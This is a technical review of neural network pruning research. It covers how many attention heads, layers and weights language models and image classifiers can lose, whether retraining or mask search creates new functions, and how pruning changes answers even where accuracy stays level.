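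Many of the surviving heads had recognisable roles. Some attended to the neighbouring word at least 90% of the time, others linked verbs to their subjects or objects, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. A model with 17 heads left still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified in the full model. With fewer heads, some that had only tracked neighbouring words took on grammatical roles too. So 10 is the number of heads the model needs after adapting to pruning, and the original model may have spread the same work over more heads.

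Adaptation is probably one reason why this study removed nearly four fifths of the heads while Michel and colleagues removed only a fifth. Another reason is that the larger figure covers only the encoder. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all 144 heads of their model, they could cut them to 75 with no loss and to 36 with a loss of about half a BLEU point. Models of the same reduced shape did slightly worse than the pruned ones when trained from scratch.

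A toy model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) suggests that a network needs roughly one head per hidden feature in the data. If there are F features and H heads, about H − F heads can be removed without serious loss. For a task with 5 features, that is about 11 heads out of 16, or about 27 out of 32. A high removable percentage may therefore reflect how many heads the designers supplied more than how the network uses them.

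### Removing whole layers

A transformer layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ)

The running sum x is the residual stream. Deleting layer l removes one term from the sum, and the next layer still receives an input of the right shape. If the layer added little, the damage should be small. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) therefore scores each layer by the similarity between its input and output, and removes the layers that change the stream least.

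Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, remove a block of consecutive layers. For every possible block of n layers, they measure the angle between the residual stream's values before and after the block. They delete the block with the smallest angle and connect the layers on either side. They then optionally retrain the network briefly to repair the mismatch, a step they call healing.

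They tested this on models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as they removed layers, then dropped to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Healing let them remove slightly more layers before accuracy dropped.

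With healing, the error in next-word prediction grew slowly and steadily with each layer removed, even in the range where exam accuracy was flat. Removing any layers made Llama-2-70B worse at GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and at HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. The same model can therefore lose nearly half its layers or none without getting worse, depending on the test.

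Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. The deeper layers might be needed more for reasoning than for stored knowledge, or they might be needed whenever the model has to write a long answer. To separate the two, they had the pruned model write out its reasoning before answering the MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of pruning, which favours the first explanation. The HellaSwag results also favour it, since that test needs no long answer and accuracy still fell as soon as pruning began. But these are three tests on one model, and they call the evidence initial.

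Newer models look less forgiving. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, removed layers without any retraining and compared their own method, LoRP, with their rerun of ShortGPT. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Layers removed | Full model | ShortGPT | LoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 6.24 | 63.42 | 27.88 |
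| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 9.92 | 24.25 | 18.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 9.71 | 230.98 | 22.18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 8.64 | 122.11 | 27.11 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 5.75 | 161.78 | 22.86 |

Perplexity after pruning depends heavily on which layers are removed. For Qwen3-8B, removing one set of seven layers gives ten times the perplexity of removing another. Even with the better choices, removing roughly a fifth to a quarter of the layers multiplies perplexity by about 2 to 4.5. These figures can't be compared directly with the MMLU results, which came from older models, a different test and, in the best cases, healing.

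### Where the redundant layers are

Most studies of language models find the redundancy in the middle and late layers, but Yun and colleagues show that its location depends on the model family. They recorded the residual stream as it entered each layer and computed the average similarity between every pair of layers, where 1 means the same direction. Their scores imply an average of about 0.45 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 for Qwen3-14B. In the Llama, OLMo and Mistral models, similarity falls quickly as layers get farther apart, so the redundant layers are neighbours. In the Qwen models, distant layers are also similar, and the pruning method LoRP works best when its cuts are spread out. Yun and colleagues warn that two layers with similar inputs don't necessarily do the same thing.

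Which layers look redundant may not be a fixed property of a model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues (2026) showing that the set of layers that looked redundant in Llama and Qwen models changed substantially with the objective used to judge them. It also cites studies of image transformers in which the similarity between layers varies with architecture, training method and size.

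One explanation for weak late layers is that the stream grows as it passes through the model. If the stream has size 10 and a layer adds a vector of size 5, the stream's direction can turn by up to 30 degrees. If the stream has grown to 100, the same addition can turn it by only about 3 degrees. *Void in Language Models* (2025) calls this the "Curse of Depth" and links it to the usual way of rescaling the stream before each layer, which makes training stable but lets the stream's variance grow quickly with depth.

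A small contribution can still be necessary. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers one at a time and measured the effect on all the later ones. Nearly every layer mattered for the word the model was about to produce. But layers in the second half depended very little on each other's results, and behaved more like separate additions to the output than steps in a long calculation.

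The paper also fitted simple linear maps between the layers of a shallower and a deeper model. Early layers matched early ones and late layers matched late ones, which suggests the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen2.5 models across sizes, training methods and task difficulty, but describes its measures as somewhat unstable.

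### The same function with and without zeros

Two networks can compute exactly the same function even if half the weights are zero in one and none are zero in the other. This is a more basic problem with counting weights than the choice of which parts to count.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Its units only add up their weighted inputs, and it passes the inputs straight through:

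h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂

y₁ = h₁ and y₂ = h₂

Each layer has four weights, two of them 1 and two of them 0, so the network is 50% sparse. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees and undo the rotation in the next layer:

h₁ = 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂ and h₂ = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂

y₁ = 0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂ and y₂ = −0.71h₁ + 0.71h₂

Substituting the first line into the second again gives y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ (0.71 stands for 1/√2, so the match is exact), but now all eight weights are nonzero and equal in magnitude. Deleting the −0.71 in the first layer changes the outputs to y₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ and y₂ = 0.5x₂. A pruning test would therefore show that the first network can lose half its weights without changing its outputs, while the second can lose none. With 1,000 hidden units, 99.9% of the weights could be zero in one network and none in an equivalent one.

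Resistance to pruning is weak evidence that a computation is complicated, since the computation may be simple along directions that don't line up with the weights or neurons being removed. This doesn't undermine successful pruning results, because they produce a sparse network that works.

Large language models have this freedom in the residual stream. Layers read from the stream and write to it through weight matrices, which can absorb a rotation and its reversal. Between layers, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its typical size. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so it can come before or after this step with the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) prunes by rotating the stream so that the new coordinates follow the directions in which activations vary most, then deleting the directions with the least variation. This removes whole rows or columns from the weight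 matrices. SliceGPT counts directions, each of which may combine thousands of the original coordinates.

Rotating the residual stream of a Llama model with half its weights removed can therefore produce an equivalent model with almost no zero weights. Still, training doesn't seem to leave the coordinates completely arbitrary, because a random rotation would spread out the few very large activations that make magnitude pruning fail in these models.

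Nonlinear functions limit this freedom to rotate coordinates. Suppose a layer turns negative numbers into zero, so that (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the layer doesn't change because it has no negative entries. Undoing the rotation then returns (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation has changed the function. An MLP applies such a step to each hidden unit separately, which ties the computation to those units. Reordering them doesn't change the function, but mixing them usually does. Researchers call the coordinates that a layer's design singles out in this way a privileged basis. An MLP's weight matrices connect these fixed units to the rotatable stream, so the number of zeros in the matrices still depends partly on the coordinates chosen for the stream.

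### Rewriting dense weights as sparse factors

If a dense matrix may be a sparse one in disguise, one can search for the sparse version. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix W by a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ AB

Replacing a weight matrix with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, inserts new intermediate units. Each unit reads from a few inputs through A and writes to a few outputs through B. This can greatly reduce the number of nonzero weights. For example, a 100 × 100 matrix of ones has 10,000 nonzero weights, but it is the product of one column and one row with 200 nonzero entries between them.

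The method fixes the total number of nonzero entries in A and B, then fits them so that AB's outputs match W's on sample activations. On one MLP matrix of GPT-2 Small, it used half as many nonzero entries as W has weights and increased the model's prediction error only slightly. By that count, the result is no sparser than a language model with half its weights pruned by Wanda. Yan and colleagues, however, were looking for small circuits for particular tasks.

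To find a circuit, the researchers ranked the intermediate units by their estimated effect on a task, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activation. The four tasks included choosing the right pronoun and completing a year so that it comes later than another. To preserve the same share of the model's preference for correct answers, their method needed fewer connections than two methods that train a replacement for the matrix. They found the same advantage in Qwen2.5 models and in one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B.

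As a control, Yan and colleagues also split the GPT-2 matrix into dense factors that reproduce it exactly, once with a standard decomposition and once with random rotations. The matrix, and so the model's behaviour, stayed the same, but the circuits needed more connections. As in the rotation example, the size of a circuit depends on the units in which researchers describe the network.

The sparse version is only an approximation, and errors add up when it replaces many matrices. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small with sparse versions that had about 68% fewer nonzero weights gave a perplexity of about 49. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered this to about 31, close to the result for a model trained with sparse weights from the start. The factors also aren't unique. Different sample texts, starting values or sparsity levels can give different units, so Yan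 and colleagues advise against treating a circuit found this way as the one true mechanism.

### Few neurons for one task, many for all tasks

An MLP has a privileged basis, so a simpler approach is to count its original neurons. Interpretability researchers have often avoided this because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Many instead train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents the activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

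Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether this extra step is needed. They gave Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences such as "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers", where the next verb must agree with a singular or plural noun. They scored each neuron by its estimated effect on the choice of verb form, kept the highest-scoring neurons and fixed the rest at their average activation.

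About 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the correct form, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder features needed. That is about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. Arora and colleagues found a similar pattern in two Gemma 2 models.

Arora and colleagues also ran this test on the MLP's output, which enters the residual stream. Circuits there had to be about 100 times larger than circuits of neurons, even though the output contains only weighted sums of the neurons' activations and so adds no new computation. They suspect that the difference arises because the neurons have a privileged basis and the residual stream doesn't.

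The figure of 200 counts only MLP neurons. The attention heads still work normally, and the neurons outside the circuit still contribute their average values. The connections are far less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and pruned the links between them, they needed about 100,000 links to recover just over 80% of the preference.

Most importantly, the figure of 200 neurons applies to a single grammatical choice, verb agreement. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the same method picked out 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. Some of them responded to Texas or to state capitals, which would be of little use for verb agreement. Measurements of activation sparsity are limited in a similar way, because Szatkowski and colleagues chose which activations to set to zero separately for each input.

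A layer can use few of its units on each input and still have almost none that pruning could remove. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units and each input activates a random 50 of them. On any one input, 95% of the units are idle. After 20 inputs, about 360 units have never been active, and after 100 inputs, only about 6.

The reverse can also happen. If each of the 1,000 units keeps only 2 of its 100 incoming weights after pruning but is active on every input, the layer is 98% sparse when measured by weights but completely dense when measured by active units.

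## Does retraining after pruning still measure the original network?

Retraining changes the weights that survive pruning, so a pruned network that performs well after retraining may compute its outputs differently from the original. For example, if a unit has two identical inputs with a weight of 0.5 on each, deleting one weight halves the output. Retraining can then raise the other weight to 1.0, which restores the output exactly. One weight is therefore enough to produce this output, although the original unit used both.

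Pruning with retraining can remove far more of a language model's weights than the 50% to 70% that one-shot methods can. How much we can infer from this about the original model depends on what the retrained model keeps from it. It could keep the values of the surviving weights, only the pattern of connections, or nothing that a new network couldn't learn by itself.

### Removing 90% of a language model's weights

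*Hidden in Plain Sight* describes BEST, a method that prunes a language model gradually while continuing to train it. Training lasts 4,000 steps and covers about 524 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first half, BEST removes more weights every 40 steps, 50 times in all. In the second half, the set of removed weights stays fixed while the remaining weights continue to train.

At each cut, BEST ranks all the weights in the model together, using the score from Optimal Brain Damage. It estimates the curvature from the squared gradients that the training algorithm already tracks. When a share u of the 50 cuts is complete, the sparsity is

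S = target × (1 − (1 − u)³)

For a target of 90% sparsity, this gives 44% after 10 cuts, 79% after 25 and 89% after 40. The cuts are large at first, when the model has the most redundant weights, and become very small near the end.

The full Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia text. The paper reports these perplexities after pruning, with the same amount of training text for both retrained versions:

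| Weights removed | Wanda, no retraining | Wanda, then retraining | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.91 | 8.06 | 7.52 |
| 90% | 9,313 | 15.61 | 11.60 |
| 95% | about 14,000 | 21.87 | 13.48 |
| 99% | about 640,000 | 44.52 | 19.67 |

Most of the improvement comes from retraining, but pruning gradually also helps. Using BEST's score to remove 90% of the weights in one step and then retraining gave a perplexity of 14.11, compared with 11.60 for gradual pruning. The difference was 0.01 at 70% sparsity and 8.68 at 99%.

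A mask that ruins the model can still be a good starting point for retraining. Magnitude pruning to 70% sparsity gave a perplexity of about 44,000, which is worse than guessing at random among the model's 32,000 possible tokens. After retraining, the same mask gave 7.72, slightly better than Wanda's 8.06. At 90% sparsity, the perplexities after retraining were 13.18 for magnitude pruning and 15.61 for Wanda. Good performance after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a mask preserved the original model's computation.

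The result also depends on how much training follows. With 67 million tokens from a different text collection, BEST lowered perplexity only to 18.84 at 90% sparsity. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* used Wanda to prune the same model to 90%, then retrained all the remaining weights on about 67 million tokens. This gave a perplexity of 31.27, twice the 15.61 that Wanda reached with the longer retraining. The original model was the same each time, and the number of weights it was using can't depend on how long someone trains it afterward.

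*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* proposes ETAPS, a method that changes the original network much less. It freezes the original weights and learns corrections for a limited number of them as it prunes. By a rough calculation, at most one in eight of the weights that survive at 90% sparsity differs from its original value. The pruned model's perplexity was 20.98, nearly four times that of the full model. This is better evidence that the original weights contain a usable small network, but ETAPS also uses the training error to choose which weights to keep, and that choice can itself add something that wasn't in the original network.

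### What the retrained model loses

BEST's models work at extreme sparsity, but less well than the original. Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks fell from 59.67% to 52.06% at 70% sparsity and 42.34% at 90%. Pruned to 90% with Wanda and not retrained, the model was useless at predicting text but still scored 32.62%, about what guessing would give.

Pruning hurts performance more on tasks that require a written answer. Pruning Qwen3-8B to 70% sparsity raised its perplexity from 6.93 to 9.00, but its accuracy on the school maths problems of GSM8K fell from 87.64% to 28.05%. At 90% sparsity, it solved 2.35%. In one problem, the task is to calculate someone's pay for 45 hours of work at $10 an hour, with 1.2 times that rate for every hour beyond 40. The full model correctly answered $460. The 70% sparse model calculated the overtime rate of $12 but added it only once,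 and answered $412. The 95% sparse model repeated parts of the question.

These models had no extra training on maths, which might have recovered some of the loss. Still, a pruned model can stay fairly good at predicting text while losing most of an ability the original had.

### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, separated the connections that survive pruning from the values those connections had learned. Their procedure keeps the connections and discards the learned values:

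1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights in each layer.
4. Reset every surviving weight to its saved starting value.
5. Train the small network that remains.

The small network is a "winning ticket" if it reaches at least the original's accuracy in no more training steps. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large, randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket before training begins. The name comes from the idea that a large network contains so many subnetworks that a few are likely to have lucky starting values.

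Repeating steps 2 to 4 finds smaller tickets than pruning once does. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, about 21% are left after seven rounds and less than 4% after fifteen. This takes a lot of compute because each round trains the network again.

On the digit classifier LeNet-300-100, tickets with 21% of the weights reached their lowest error on held-out examples 38% sooner than the full network. Accuracy peaked at about 0.3 points above the original with 13.5% of the weights, and fell back to the original level at 3.6%. Three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 stayed above their original accuracy while more than 2% of their weights remained.

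To test whether the starting values mattered, Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random values. On LeNet, accuracy then fell below the original network's when 21% of the weights were left, while the real tickets didn't fall below it until 2.9% were left. At 21%, the real ticket also learned 2.5 times as fast as the version with new values. The mask alone may have helped in two of the convolutional networks, where accuracy with new values at first held steady or improved as weights were pruned.

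A winning ticket shows that a small network could have learned the task from the beginning, but not that the large network relied on those few connections once trained, because the experiment resets their weights to their initial values before retraining. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, but did not test, that training finds a well-initialised subset of the weights and mainly trains that subset. If so, winning tickets would reveal something about how the full network works.

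The procedure was also less reliable in deeper networks, where at higher learning rates it found winning tickets only if the learning rate rose gradually at the start of training. A later variant, called rewinding, changes step 4 by resetting the surviving weights to their values from partway through training, often from an early step, rather than to their initial values. A rewound ticket therefore keeps some of what the full network learned, so its success can't be due to lucky random values alone.

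### Random masks that work as well

Even the choice of which connections to keep in each layer may not matter. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) took tickets from three pruning methods, including a one-step version of the lottery ticket procedure, and shuffled the mask within each layer. If a layer had kept 100 of its 1,000 weights, the shuffled mask kept 100 chosen at random. After training, the shuffled tickets were as accurate as the originals on CIFAR-10, for VGG19 and ResNet32.

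Su and colleagues also tried choosing the mask with useless data. They pruned the networks using training images with scrambled pixels and random labels. When they then trained the tickets on the real images, accuracy again didn't fall.

Finally, they set the share of weights to keep in each layer by a simple rule that used no data, and chose the weights at random. For VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where the full network scored 93.70%, they got these accuracies:

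| Weights removed | Lottery ticket | Random mask |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.66% | 93.77% |
| 95% | 93.39% | 93.42% |

These differences are within the variation between runs. For these networks, pruning had found a workable number of weights for each layer, but the particular connections it kept were no better than the same number of others.

This seems to conflict with the earlier result on starting values. A shuffled ticket has new starting values as well as new connections, because each newly chosen weight starts from its own random value. Frankle and Carbin found that new values hurt LeNet, but Su and colleagues found that new values and connections together did no harm to VGG19 or ResNet32. The two studies used different networks, training settings and pruning schedules, any of which might explain the difference. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024)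 names the lack of an agreed experimental setup as a problem for the field.

Some masks do contain useful information. Su and colleagues found one method that passed their checks, and it used weights from partway through training. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that its tickets for ResNet-20 consistently beat versions with shuffled masks or new starting values, especially at high sparsity. Its method kept about the same share of each layer as competing methods did, so the advantage probably came from the particular weights it chose. Each pruning method therefore has to be tested to see whether the connections it keeps are special, and shuffling the mask is an easy way to do that.

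### Pruning against training a new network

Another way to test what a pruned network inherits from the original is to train a new network of the same size. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this with convolutional image classifiers in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings: new networks matched or beat networks of the same shape produced by structured pruning, but on larger tasks they fell short of those produced by weight pruning.

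Liu, Sun and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is valuable for the architecture it finds rather than the weights it keeps. If so, a pruned network that performs well after retraining shows what size of network is enough for the task, but provides little evidence about how the original network performed it.

Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with language models. They trained a model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it with one of several methods, and retrained what remained on another 50 billion. They then trained new networks from random weights, giving them either the same 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks:

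| Pruning method | What it removes | Pruned and retrained | New, 50 billion tokens | New, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron depth | Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Minitron width | MLP units and stream coordinates | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Attention heads and MLP units | 66.5% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | MLP units and stream coordinates | 65.9% | 58.4% | 65.3% |
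| Wanda 2:4 | Two in every four weights | 66.7% | 61.5% | 66.2% |
| SparseGPT 2:4 | Two in every four weights | 66.7% | 62.1% | 67.1% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |
| SparseGPT | Single weights | 67.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |

When the pruned model and a new network were each trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned model scored 3.7 to 8.8 points higher in every comparison. The surviving weights must therefore have kept something useful from the first 200 billion tokens of training, even when pruning had destroyed the model's performance. After Minitron width pruning, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 36,762. Retraining on 50 billion tokens lowered it to 9.01, while the new network reached 11.17 with the same data.

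The results were mixed when the new network was trained on all 250 billion tokens. The network with fewer layers did better when trained from scratch, with 66.2% accuracy against 64.4% for the pruned model. Training it from scratch also took less computation, because the pruned model was full size for its first 200 billion tokens. For this method, keeping layers from a trained model gave no lasting advantage in accuracy over starting again.

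The network pruned with Wanda kept a small advantage over the new network, 68.1% against 67.2%. Both used the same mask, but the new network started from random values, so the comparison tests whether inheriting the trained values helped, not whether the mask was useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surviving weights contain knowledge that more training data can't fully replace. They also point out that a sparse network with a fixed mask is hard to train from scratch, so the new network's lower score may be partly due to a bad starting point.

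The 0.9-point gap is also small. Xu and colleagues estimate the sampling error on each of the eight tasks at between 0.4 and 2.2 points. If those errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between two averages is about 0.6 points. Wanda's lead is therefore only suggestive, but the 1.8-point loss for layer removal is harder to explain by chance. They trained each model only once, so variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

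Xu and colleagues conclude that pruning keeps its advantage when it removes individual weights but loses it when it removes larger parts. The table only partly supports this. FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which remove larger parts, still beat the new networks, while SparseGPT 2:4 didn't. Xu and colleagues advise judging the advantage of weight pruning task by task.

When layers were removed, inheriting the original network's weights helped less as pruning became more severe. When the pruned network and a new network were each trained on 50 billion tokens, the pruned one led by 3.7 points with half the layers remaining and had no lead with only 2 of 32. The lead also shrank with more retraining. With half the layers remaining, it was 10.9 points after each network had trained on 10 billion tokens and 0.8 after 500 billion. By contrast, a width-pruned model still led by 5.1 points after losing 81%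 of its weights.

None of these comparisons shows directly how a retrained model computes its answers. If a pruned model keeps an advantage over a new network after retraining, it has kept something useful from the original network, but it may use it in a new way. If the new network does equally well, that score can be reached without anything from the original, though the pruned model may still depend on what it kept.

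### How a mask can build a new function

Choosing a mask can itself be a form of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) applied masks to networks with untrained weights. With masks chosen by a simple rule, these networks classified handwritten digits with 86% accuracy and CIFAR-10 images with 41%, compared with about 10% for guessing on either. Training the masks directly raised accuracy to about 95% or more on the digits and 65% or more on CIFAR-10.

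In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) gave each weight in a randomly weighted network a score and kept only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training adjusted the scores but never changed the weights. In a large network, they found a subnetwork that was smaller than ResNet-34, an ordinary image classifier trained on ImageNet, but matched its accuracy.

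The random network couldn't classify images before the search, so all the information about the task came from the choice of which weights to keep. A mask over a million weights has a million yes-or-no settings, and adjusting them to reduce error can train a network to do a task just as adjusting the weights can.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target network within certain limits, a large enough random network almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function without any change to its weights.

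The clearest explanation uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. Suppose the target network has a connection that multiplies its input by 0.27. The random network has five paths between the same two points, which multiply the input by

0.62, −0.35, 0.18, −0.81 and 0.44

With all five paths open, the network multiplies its input by their sum, 0.08. Keeping only the first two gives 0.62 − 0.35 = 0.27, exactly the target. A different target needs a different mask. For example, keeping only the first and third gives 0.80, and keeping only the last two gives −0.37.

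Five paths allow 32 masks, and for any target between −1 and 1, one of the resulting sums comes within 0.09. Each extra path doubles the number of masks, so 15 paths allow 32,768. The sums become so dense that a modest number of random values can approximate any target in the range very closely. Halving the acceptable error requires only a roughly constant number of extra paths.

Repeating this for every connection in the target network gives an approximate copy of the whole network. Each path passes through an extra hidden unit, so the random network has two layers for every layer of the target. Hidden units usually turn negative sums into zero, so the construction uses separate paths for positive and negative inputs. If every connection is accurate enough, the total error in the output is small.

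Pensia, Rajput and colleagues (2020) used this argument in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* to shrink the random network that the proof requires. The random network needs to be twice as deep as the target, and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the product of the target's width and depth. The earlier proof by Malach and colleagues needed a much wider network.

These proofs show that a suitable mask exists, but they don't provide a fast way to find it. They also don't show whether ordinary training produces networks that work this way. But they do show that a successful mask search isn't enough to prove that the original network was already performing the task.

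In the example, the full set of paths multiplied its input by 0.08. The search found a mask that removes three of those paths, and the remaining network multiplies by 0.27. The three paths had affected the original output, so removing them created a new function instead of revealing one that the network already computed. The same problem arises when researchers search for a small circuit inside a trained model.

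### Why the choice of score matters

This objection applies much less to one-shot pruning with a score that ignores the task. For a given network and sparsity, magnitude pruning within each layer produces the same mask whatever the task. If it keeps two of the five random values, it keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.62 and −0.81, which add up to −0.19. This method would reach a target of 0.27 only by luck. If a trained network still performs a complicated task after this kind of pruning, the surviving weights almost certainly got that ability from the original training.

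Other methods let the task influence the result more. Wanda and SparseGPT both use sample text, but neither checks whether the model's predictions are correct. BEST uses the model's prediction errors to choose the mask at 50 points and trains the surviving weights throughout, so it is far more able to create computation that the original network didn't have.

One useful control is to run the same mask search on a network with random weights. If the resulting subnetwork performs nearly as well as the one found in the trained network, most of the ability probably comes from the mask. A large gap would suggest that the trained weights matter, although the search could still have combined them in a way the original network did not.

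Wanda can remove half of Llama-2-7B's weights without retraining and leave a working model, so the remaining half must already have contained most of what the model needs to predict text. At 90% sparsity, the same method makes the model unusable. A better mask might exist, but the 90% sparse versions that do work all needed further training, so they don't show that the original model was already computing with so few weights.

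## Are the removed weights useless?

Pruning can leave accuracy unchanged even if the removed weights were doing something. Accuracy is an average, so it can hide large losses on a few kinds of example, or new mistakes offset by new correct answers. A removed weight may also have done a job that another part of the network duplicates or can take over.

### Damage on difficult examples

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, 30 times at each of several sparsities, removing the smallest weights during training. They compared these networks with 30 unpruned ones on ImageNet. They counted a class as affected if its accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did, and an image as changed if the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned networks.

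| Weights removed | Accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | Changed images (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The counts at 30% sparsity may be mostly noise. The test for affected classes has a 5% threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass it by chance. Hooker and colleagues also tested networks with weights stored at half the usual precision, which hardly changes a network, and still found 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. But noise can't explain the counts at 70% and 90%. At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy had fallen by less than 2 points, yet accuracy on more than a third of the classes had changed by a significantly different amount. The classes that got worse lost more, on average, than the others gained.

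The changed images were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a separate check, 85 people examined a mix of changed and unchanged images. They judged that 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the unchanged ones. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the changed images and 9% of the unchanged ones.

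Hooker and colleagues suggest that unpruned networks use most of their capacity to represent rare and unusual examples. The results fit that idea, but they also have a simpler explanation. Networks tend to classify unusual images by narrow margins, and any disturbance to a network changes its narrowest decisions first.

Pruning also makes networks more sensitive to altered images, as it did with VGG16. Liebenwein and colleagues found an even larger gap for ResNet18 on ImageNet, where the removable share of weights fell from 85.8% on ordinary images to an average of 63.6% on altered ones. For ResNet20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the removable share fell rapidly to zero as they added more random noise, even though people could still easily recognise the images. They propose measuring a network's spare capacity by its lowest or average removable share across many kinds of test.

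The removed weights helped the original network handle altered images, but a network may not need them if its training includes such images. When Liebenwein and colleagues included nine kinds of damage in the training images, pruned networks regained much of the lost robustness, though some kinds of damage still reduced the share of weights that could be removed.

### Answers that change while the score stays level

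Suppose a language model gets 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right. After pruning, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right. Its accuracy is still 80%, even though it now misses a tenth of the questions it used to get right.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls these changes "flips" and counts them in both directions, so the flip rate here is 16%. Most of the paper's experiments used quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, but pruning produced the same pattern. As more of Llama-2-13B's weights were removed with Wanda, its accuracy on the MMLU exam barely changed while flips rose steadily. Removing the model's last layers had a similar effect.

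The gains and losses nearly balance, even though any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while only one of the three other options for a wrong answer is right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the gap in probability between a model's top two options. On MMLU, the average gap for the chat version of Llama-2-70B was 0.76 when its answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Wrong answers are therefore easier to change. One form of 4-bit quantisation changed 13.2% of this model's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones. A wrong answer that changes also becomes right more than a third of the time, because the remaining options aren't equally likely.

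A flip doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost knowledge. In the invented exam, suppose the model answers 64 questions correctly with a wide gap and 4 incorrectly with a wide gap. On the other 32, two options are almost tied and one of them is right, so the model gets about 16 of these by luck. If pruning in effect makes the model choose at random again between the two, about 8 lucky answers turn wrong and 8 unlucky ones turn right. These are the same counts as before, although the model has lost nothing it could reliably do. Flips show that the removed weights influenced the answers, but you have to look at the gaps before pruning to tell whether those weights supported firm answers or only settled near-ties.

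Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 copies of 19 models, altered by methods including magnitude pruning, Wanda, SparseGPT, layer removal, quantisation and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their top predictions for the next token differed. If an alteration moved 10% of the probability from some tokens to others, about 10% of the top predictions changed. For the same overall change in predictions, compression shifted the gap between the top two tokens much as random noise did, and narrowed it about as often as it widened it. Felicio adds that two methods can change the same number of top predictions but do different amounts of harm.

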